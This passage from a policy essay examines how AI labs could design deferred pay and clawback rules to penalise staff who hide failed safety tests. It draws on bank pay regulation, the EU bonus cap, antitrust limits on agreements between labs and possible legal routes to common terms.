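Loans secured on shares cause different problems. Suppose an employee borrows $300,000 against 6,000 vested shares worth $600,000. The lender has first claim on the shares, so a clawback might recover only half their value. The loan also gives the employee more reason to fear a delay. If the loan cannot exceed 60% of the shares' value, a 20% fall in the price forces the employee to repay $12,000 at once. An executive who had borrowed $300 million on the same terms would have to repay $12 million.

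Insurance against forfeiture undermines the scheme most directly, because the employee pays the same premium whether or not they are careful. The SEC's rule on recovering executives' pay bars companies from paying for such insurance, but executives may buy it themselves. Huskins and Lopez, writing for an insurance broker, report that the few policies available had low limits and high premiums. They suggest that companies might raise bonuses by roughly the cost of the insurance, which would largely defeat the ban. The market may be small only because recoveries are rare, so a lab that regularly cancelled pay could create more demand.

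UK banks must get all their staff to promise not to hedge their pay. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement, hedging includes any deal in which a third party pays an employee an amount linked to a cut in the employee's pay. The rule is hard to enforce because a bank can't easily see a private agreement or a spouse's trading account. American rules are looser and only require listed companies to disclose their policy on hedging.

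A lab could make each unit vest only if the employee has not hedged it, borrowed against it or insured it, and ask for a signed declaration confirming this every year. California's insurance code helps a little, since it stops insurers from covering losses that people cause wilfully, such as by hiding a failed test. An employee who was only careless might still be able to claim.

### Moving pay out of reach

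The EU's bonus cap limited a banker's variable pay to 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agreed. The example employee, with $600,000 of variable pay and a $300,000 salary, would be at the upper limit.

*Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation* (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, 2018) followed executives at 45 large banks in 14 EU countries. The banks lowered the maximum bonus and raised fixed pay, so executives could expect about as much as before. Sakalauskaite and Harris found the same pattern among a wider group of risk takers at six UK banks. When someone's bonus came close to the 200% limit, their fixed pay grew around 5% more over the next year than that of similar colleagues, and their total pay did not grow significantly more slowly.

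The banks made this change mainly through role-based allowances, which are fixed payments tied to a particular job. They pay these in cash, and malus doesn't apply to them. Only about 4% of the risk takers in the sample were near the limit, so the cost to the banks was probably small. But the cap weakened malus for the people with the largest bonuses relative to their salaries.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority and Financial Conduct Authority removed the cap from 31 October 2023, largely for this reason. Some banks then reversed the shift. According to ISS's *October 2025 UK Bankers’ Remuneration Rules Update* (2025), HSBC dropped an allowance that had been worth 150% of its former chief executive's base salary. Barclays nearly halved its executive directors' fixed pay and raised their maximum variable pay from 233% to 800% of base salary.

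A study described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog found that top managers' total pay at UK banks rose by about 17%, or $2.43 million each, in 2024 relative to that of their peers at EU banks. Their fixed pay did not change, so removing the bonus cap made more pay subject to malus but also made them more expensive to employ.

A lab should therefore set deferred pay as a share of total pay, counting every allowance and sign-on payment, rather than cap bonuses. Suppose the example employee persuades the lab to convert half of a $200,000 yearly deferred award into salary. Total pay stays at $900,000, but the amount at risk after four years falls from $800,000 to $400,000. If the lab must defer 22% of all pay, relabelling deferred pay as salary does not reduce the amount at risk.

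### Waivers and make-up grants

A board that wants to keep a star researcher can waive the penalty. It can also cancel $200,000 of this year's award and add $200,000 to the next one, which is harder to notice because grants vary from year to year.

UK banks have to record what each employee would have received before a cut, the reason for the cut and its value. If someone checks these records, a later grant that makes up for the cut is easier to trace. The SEC's rule gives boards less discretion, letting them decide not to recover pay only in a few narrow cases, such as when recovery would cost more than it brought in.

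Another UK rule is a better model for labs. If a bank wants to convert someone's unvested shares into another form of pay, for example because they are leaving to work for a financial regulator, the supervisory statement expects it to make a reasoned case and wait for the Prudential Regulation Authority not to object. A lab could give its judging panel a similar veto:

> The company needs the panel's written consent to waive a penalty or change the terms of an unvested award. For two years after a penalty, it may not give the employee a grant above the median for their level.

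Managers could still get round this by promoting the employee to a level with larger grants, so the panel would have to see promotions too.

Each year, the lab should also publish how much pay it cancelled, how much it waived and how many cases it investigated. If the scheme covers only 20 decision makers, colleagues may guess who lost money, so it may be fairer to name only the top executives. Even totals alone would show if a lab had several serious incidents and never cancelled any pay.

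### The problem of going first

Competition for researchers is the most common objection to a lab adopting any of these measures alone. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years to one researcher. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that elite researchers also get favourable vesting terms. A lab that deferred pay for longer would be doing so when several others have dropped or shortened their waiting periods.

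Deferral costs little compared with what rivals offer the most sought-after people. Compensating all 200 people covered by the middle rule for a four-year wait would cost about $8 million a year at a 10% discount rate, while Meta's reported offer to one person was worth $62.5 million a year. The larger risk is that a rival tells recruits its own stock comes without a malus clause.

Besides money, researchers also choose employers for computing power and influence over what the lab builds, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). In 2025, 80% of the staff Anthropic had hired at least two years earlier were still there, compared with 64% at Meta, Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic's rising share value may explain much of that gap. An OpenAI investor told Curi that labs must prioritise safety if they want to keep their best researchers. Those researchers might well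 accept a clause against hiding test results, particularly if the same contract protected their equity when they raised concerns.

### Why labs can't simply agree on terms

If every lab adopted the same terms, none would lose staff over them, but agreeing on those terms could be a crime in America, where antitrust law treats employers as competitors for workers. Federal guidelines from January 2025 cover agreements about salaries "or other terms of compensation", according to Morgan Lewis (2025). Deferral and malus plainly qualify. A pact not to buy out each other's staff would look even worse, because it would discourage people from changing jobs. Employers that exchange pay data also face scrutiny under the guidelines, Pillsbury notes, so even comparing draft schemes carries some risk.

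Prosecutors had lost several such trials by the time the guidelines came out, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and FTC Issue New Antitrust Guidelines* (2025), but they won a jury conviction for wage-fixing that April. Private lawsuits can also be expensive. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million in 2015 to settle claims that they had agreed not to recruit each other's engineers.

A safety motive may not protect an agreement between labs from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The UK study also suggests that the bonus cap benefited banks by restraining competition for staff, and labs could likewise use a safety agreement to hold down pay.

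Each lab can still adopt terms independently and publish them. It can also announce that it will honour other labs' findings against people it hires, provided it makes no agreement with those labs to do so.

### Routes to common terms

| Route | Whom it binds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Every lab it names, including new ones | Slow to pass, and a later government can relax it |
| Licence | Any lab that needs permission to train or release a model | Requires a licensing system first |
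| Procurement condition | Labs that want government contracts | A lab can give up the contract |
| Investor or insurer demand | Labs that need money or cover | Investors may prefer speed |
| Voluntary adoption | One lab | The same lab can drop it |

A statute is the only one of these options that could make buy-out rules work across the whole industry. It would also mostly solve the antitrust problem, because the labs wouldn't need to agree on anything among themselves. A California statute could also state that cancelling pay under a safety clause doesn't break the state's wage laws. The record is discouraging, since US agencies still haven't finished the bank pay rule that Congress ordered in 2010. But labs no longer oppose all regulation. OpenAI recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California, Curi reports.

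Investors look less likely to demand malus. OpenAI's investors used their influence to remove a cap on their profits, not to slow the company down. An insurer with billions at stake would have a better reason to demand it, but no insurer yet has that much at stake in a frontier lab.

Voluntary adoption by a leading lab is the quickest route. It would also give legislators real contracts to copy and some evidence on whether staff leave because of them. A lab could start with malus for concealment, which costs honest staff very little, and commit to longer deferral only once a law covers its rivals.

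### Would the rules drive researchers away?

Critics of such rules argue that the people who most dislike them would move to less careful companies or countries, leaving the world no safer. Banks made a similar complaint. The EU bonus cap applied to UK-based banks' risk takers worldwide, but to foreign banks' risk takers only in the UK. WTW (2025), a pay consultancy, says the cap made regulated firms less competitive. Chief executives also left UK banks more often after the 2010 pay code.

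More reassuringly, Colonnello and colleagues found no exodus of talented executives under the cap. Departures rose, but mainly among chief executives of poorly performing banks. However, banks had made up for the cap by raising their staff's fixed pay, which a lab should avoid. A lab would have to compensate its staff with a larger deferred award instead.

China is the country people usually have in mind. Top AI specialists there can earn about $2.8 million a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). That is more than most American lab staff receive, but far below the largest American offers. The moves described in the article are mostly between Chinese employers, with roughly 30 engineers going from ByteDance to Tencent, so they are weak evidence of whether anyone would emigrate over pay terms. For the example employee,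 a four-year wait is worth about $41,000 a year, less than 5% of their package, and few people would move to another country for that.

Moving to a startup across town is much easier, and a law that covered only today's largest labs would encourage it. The law should apply to any company that uses more than a set amount of computing power to train a model, so that a startup comes under the same rules once its models become comparably dangerous.
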